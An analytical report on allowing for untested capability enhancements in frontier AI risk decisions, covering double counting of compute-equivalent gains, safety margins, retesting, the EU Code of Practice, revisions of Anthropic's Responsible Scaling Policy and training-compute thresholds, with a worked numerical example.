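Once a developer trains an enhancement into a model, the model's ordinary score includes the gain. Suppose an enhancement has a CEG of 5 on this year's model, and next year's model uses five times the training compute with the enhancement trained in. If the gain is the same at both scales, next year's model performs like an unenhanced model with 25 times this year's compute. A forecaster who then multiplies by 5 for the enhancement counts the gain twice and gets 125, an overestimate equal to a full year of growth in compute.

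Double counting is harder to notice when a forecaster starts from a trend. Scores from recent years include the benefit of reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimated to be equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. Someone who extends that trend and then adds a factor of 10 for reasoning counts that benefit twice. The high forecast from Pimpale and colleagues also includes past improvements in scaffolds, so a forecaster who starts from it should add only the effect of scaffolds improving faster than before.

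*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* applies this rule to the SaferAI estimate. It repeats the figure of about 10 times a year, warns of "very serious limitations", and advises counting enhancements only where other estimates leave them out. Its overall estimate for better software, 6.3 times a year, is lower than SaferAI's figure for enhancements alone, so Lifland evidently gave SaferAI's figure little weight.

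To avoid double counting, a forecaster can list the enhancements that the starting model or trend already includes, and multiply only by the gain that each of the others adds on top of those already in place. A technique may still add something after a developer has trained a model to do something similar. For example, OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length without being told to, but its scores still tended to improve when a prompt asked it to think for longer.

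## How should risk decisions allow for enhancements nobody has tried?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to act, for example by adding safeguards or keeping the weights private. Evaluators can't observe the ability directly, so they choose a test score to represent the threshold and compare the model's score with it. But the model's score shows only what one team got the model to do by a certain date, while the danger depends on what anyone will get it to do afterwards.

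METR's example protocol from 2024 sets out a procedure for dealing with this. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. METR's example is a chance of catastrophe below 1% over the developer's whole existence, which may leave less than 0.1% for the next few increases in scale. The developer then estimates how likely a model with a given score would be to cause a catastrophe, which fixes the threshold. Finally, it adjusts the measured score before comparing the two. The model passes if

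measured score + missed capability + later capability < threshold

The safety margin allows for both missed capability, which the testers could have found with better elicitation, and later capability, which new enhancements or more spending could add while the decision stands. Adding a 10-point margin to the score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 10 points.

The right adjustment depends on what the developer wants to do with the model. A developer who publishes the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by other people, and even storing the weights carries a risk of theft. A score that is low enough for storing the weights may therefore be too high for publishing them.

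### Four ways to allow for untested enhancements

Testing with the best known enhancements helps evaluators miss less of a model's capability, but it can't show what future techniques will add. Even experienced teams leave out known enhancements. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its evaluations in 2024 lacked chain-of-thought prompting or a way to choose the best of several answers, though both were already standard.

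A safety margin covers some of what the tests miss. Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering the success rate needed to pass a task, or the number of tasks a model must pass to count as capable. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, which they give as an example, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the evaluation threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%. The 10% pass mark also allows for repeated attempts, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each will produce at least one success 65% of the time.

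The third response is to retest regularly, so that the margin has to last only until the developer can act on the next result. Suppose new techniques raise a model's score by 1.5 points a month, an evaluation takes one month, and installing safeguards takes two. If the developer tests every six months, the margin has to cover nine months of progress, or 13.5 points. Testing every three months reduces that to six months, or 9 points.

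However, testing more often can make each test less thorough. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the example, the longer interval is better only if evaluators use the extra time to find at least 4.5 points that a rushed evaluation would miss.

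Developers can also restrict who modifies the model. A company that hosts its model can decline to fine-tune it for unknown customers, limit how often they use it and look for signs of misuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that developers who monitor use and respond to what they find may need smaller margins and less exhaustive testing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, lists staged access among its examples of safeguards. Under staged access, a developer might start with vetted users and gradually admit others. These controls prevent unwanted fine-tuning better than they prevent unwanted scaffolds, because scaffolds require only ordinary access to the model.

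### When the weights leave the developer's control

These responses depend to different degrees on the developer keeping control of the weights.

| Response | Developer hosts the model | Someone steals the weights | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known enhancements | Guides the choice of safeguards | Shows what the thief can probably do | Useful for the decision only before release, and must include fine-tuning |
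| Safety margin | Has to last until the developer can act on the next test | Helps only if the developer allowed for theft beforehand | Has to last as long as people use copies |
| Retesting | Can lead to new safeguards or withdrawal | Gives a warning | Gives a warning |
| Restricting modification | Works against fine-tuning and some misuse | Still works for everyone except the thief | Doesn't work |

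A warning still has some value. If a new scaffold makes a public model much better at finding software flaws, companies can hurry to repair their programs, and the developer can take the result into account before publishing another model. But withdrawing or recalling the model, two of the measures in the European Commission's Code for a model with unacceptable risk, would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

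The Code's security duties also end once the weights are public, and they don't apply to a model that is less capable than some public one. That is reasonable for theft, because a thief would gain little. But it means that controlling the risk depends almost entirely on the decision to publish, which the developer has to get right the first time.

### The rules in late 2026

The Code's rules on elicitation are the most detailed of those compared here. Developers who sign it must use at least state-of-the-art methods to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". They must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario", and match the tools and scaffolds of the model's expected use. Matching misuse actors and matching expected use can require different tests. For example, a model sold as a writing assistant may have no command line in ordinary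 use, but an attacker would supply one.

Evaluation teams must have enough computing power, staff and time. The European Commission considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. METR had half that time for its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Teams should also have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The Code also requires a safety margin that takes into account "capability improvements after the time of assessment", under-elicitation and the possibility that safeguards will fail. The margin must be "appropriate", but the Code gives no number or formula. Signatories must explain their margins to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model and describe the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary, so outsiders may be unable to check whether a margin is wide enough.

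Signatories must update that report if something seriously undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. The Code's examples include "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". For their most capable models, they must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless neither the model's capabilities nor the ways people can use it have changed. A developer could read that exception as applying whenever it hasn't altered the model itself, even if outsiders have built a much better scaffold. The general duty to update would still apply, but only once the developer learned of the scaffold. The Code's suggestions for finding out include watching software repositories and public forums.

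Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for severe risks, has become less specific about margins. The first version, from 2023, required tests every three months and a sixfold scaling buffer. The buffer meant that the tests should give a warning before a model reached a threshold, even if its scale grew six times. Anthropic later found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer. It relied on rough predictions instead, because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence.

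The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an online discussion of that version, describes two triggers for a full new assessment, either the passing of six months or a more than fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. A new scaffold wouldn't necessarily raise effective compute, so the time limit was the more useful trigger for enhancements.

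Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced most of this in February 2026. Its main text has no specific standard for elicitation. The closest commitment is to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead. For the most serious dangers, that argument has to cover attackers who steal and modify the weights. Anthropic makes this recommendation for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow it if competitors don't. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

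| Rules | Safety margin | When to assess again |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code (2025) | Required; the developer chooses and justifies its size | When the case for safety weakens; at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Sixfold scaling buffer | Every three months |
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | "Sufficiently far away" from the thresholds | After six months or a more than fourfold increase in effective compute |
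| Anthropic, version 3.0 (2026) | No stated size | A public risk report every three to six months, plus an analysis of any significantly more capable new public model |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, lists version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Because OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss, it adjusted its tests to include worst-case fine-tuning.

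Developers' reported practices can also be compared with the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flexible token limits, and that some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons used five attempts per question. Both practices allow for extra inference compute, but a determined attacker could make far more than five attempts.

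*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment from December 2025, found the frameworks of 12 companies weak overall. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%, for a version of its framework earlier than 3.0. A developer could get half marks on elicitation without tying it to what attackers would do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and without a stated tolerance, nobody can judge whether a safety margin is wide enough. The reviewers graded written commitments, so some companies may elicit their models better than their frameworks require.

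### One decision with three margins

Suppose a model scores 45 out of 100 on a test of a dangerous skill, and the developer must restrict it if its true capability reaches 60. Two new enhancements have just appeared, and nobody has tried either on this model. Each had a CEG of 5 when researchers tested it alone on similar models. On this test, a tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points, so each enhancement is worth about 8.4 points.

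The evaluators have to assume something about how the two gains combine. The table uses three overlap ratios.

| Assumption | CEG of the pair | Margin in points | Adjusted score | Verdict | Measured score must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (ratio 0.6) | 6.9 | 10.1 | 55.1 | Release | 49.9 |
| Gains multiply (ratio 1) | 25 | 16.8 | 61.8 | Restrict | 43.2 |
| Synergy (ratio 1.3) | 66 | 21.8 | 66.8 | Restrict | 38.2 |

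The measurements are the same in every row, but the model passes only if the gains overlap. A model that scored 40 would fail only under synergy. A sixfold scaling buffer like Anthropic's would add about 9 points on this test, enough for the model to pass, but none of the buffer would be left for the growth in scale it was meant to cover.

Chance can also change whether the model passes. With 100 tasks, the measured score is typically off by about 5 points. If the model had scored 50, it would have failed even with the overlap margin, and if it had scored 40, it would have passed with the margin for multiplied gains.

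If the evaluators assume that the gains multiply but the gains actually overlap, the developer restricts a model that would have reached only 55, and doctors, researchers and security staff lose a useful tool or wait months for it. If the evaluators assume overlap but the enhancements reinforce each other, the developer releases a model that other people then raise to 67, well into the dangerous range.

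In the factorial experiments, enhancements overlapped more often than they reinforced each other. Suppose the evaluators therefore assign a probability of 60% to overlap, 25% to multiplication and 15% to synergy. The model will then most likely stay below the threshold, but it has a 40% chance of crossing it. Whether to accept that chance depends on how the harm from releasing the model compares with the benefits lost by restricting it. Suppose restricting the model would lose 10 units of benefit, while releasing a model that crosses the threshold would cause 100 units of harm if the weights are public, but only 15 if the developer hosts the model and can add safeguards after the next test.

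Releasing the weights then has an expected loss of 40 units, compared with 10 for restricting the model and 6 for hosting it without restrictions. The developer should therefore withhold the weights but can offer the unrestricted hosted version. With these invented losses, releasing the weights is worthwhile only if the chance of crossing is below 10%, while unrestricted hosting is worthwhile up to 67%.

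The evaluators could also delay the decision and test the pair. They would then measure the overlap instead of assuming it, and would need a margin only for enhancements they couldn't test. Testing is especially important for pairs such as repeated attempts and a checker, because none of the three margins would cover their joint gain.

### How wide should the margin be?

Anthropic's experience in 2024 supports keeping a wide margin. In its official review, Anthropic called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. An employee who had worked on the policy corrected this in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, writing that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that it didn't matter because the models were far enough from the thresholds. If the models had been close to a threshold, the same under-elicitation could have led to the wrong decision.

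Developers also can't predict well how large a margin they need. When an estimate is this uncertain and the damage could be permanent, a narrow margin needs more justification than a wide one.

But a margin can be so wide that the test no longer matters. On the test in the example, Lifland and colleagues' combined CEG of about 45,000 would add 56 points, so any model scoring above about 4 would fail. Much of that margin would count gains that a well-elicited model already has.

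If margins are so wide that they flag every model as dangerous, including plainly harmless ones, companies and officials will learn to ignore the warnings. Developers may also abandon rules they find too burdensome. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did, but version 3.0 dropped that unconditional commitment. The company blamed competition rather than false alarms, so this isn't direct evidence against wide margins. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the change, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. Likewise, a margin that a developer will waive under pressure gives less protection than a smaller one it will keep.

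To get early warnings while limiting the burden of false alarms, METR proposes that evaluators set a very cautious threshold for the first test. If the model reaches it, the developer pauses and builds better tests instead of immediately taking expensive precautions. A developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the result it wants, so METR recommends that independent experts examine them. With that check, a wide margin seems right for deciding when to investigate further, and a narrower one for deciding when to restrict a hosted model. Publishing weights still calls for the wide margin, because the developer can't undo publication if later tests reveal a danger.

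This approach works best while models are well below the thresholds. In 2024, METR thought that a model with a time horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. In June 2026, its lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. Once a model is that close, any honestly chosen margin will put it over the threshold, and the developer has to show that its safeguards would work even if the model had the dangerous ability.

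### Rules based on training compute

Some rules use a training compute threshold instead of a test score. The duties in the Code apply to models with "systemic risk". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the AI Act identifies these models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Enhancements that use little compute barely raise a model's total training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the limit of 10²⁵, then fine-tunes it with another 1% and gets a CEG of 10 on a dangerous task. The total rises only to 5.05 × 10²⁴, but on that task the model performs like an unenhanced model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the limit. A better prompt or scaffold could have a similar effect without adding to the total.

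Enforcement could also miss enhancements. If governments tracked large collections of AI chips, they could find training runs like GPT-4's, whose computing cost Davidson and colleagues put at about $50 million, but they wouldn't find someone fine-tuning a model for less than 1% of that. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend extending the rules to enhancements and to how people use the models.

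Supporters of compute limits reply that the limits are only a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that training compute tends to rise with capability, and that developers can estimate it before a model exists and outsiders can verify it. A regulator can use training compute to choose which models deserve closer attention, then use tests to decide which safeguards each one needs. The regulator also doesn't have to find everyone who might write a scaffold, as long as the original model's developer has tested it with scaffolds at least as good as theirs.

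This defence works well for models above the limit but less well for those just below it, which the first filter exempts from the tests that would reveal the mistake. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would cover enhancements with a CEG of up to 10, but would also bring in many more models, most of them probably harmless. The CEG often has no meaning for agent tasks, so there is no obvious way to calculate how far to lower the limit for them.

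A second trigger, such as a high score on a quick capability test, could identify a smaller model that enhancements have made dangerous. Signatories to the European Commission's Code already have to run lighter evaluations at points they choose, which can depend on inference compute or on who has access. But these duties cover only models already classified as having systemic risk, so someone else would have to test the smaller ones.
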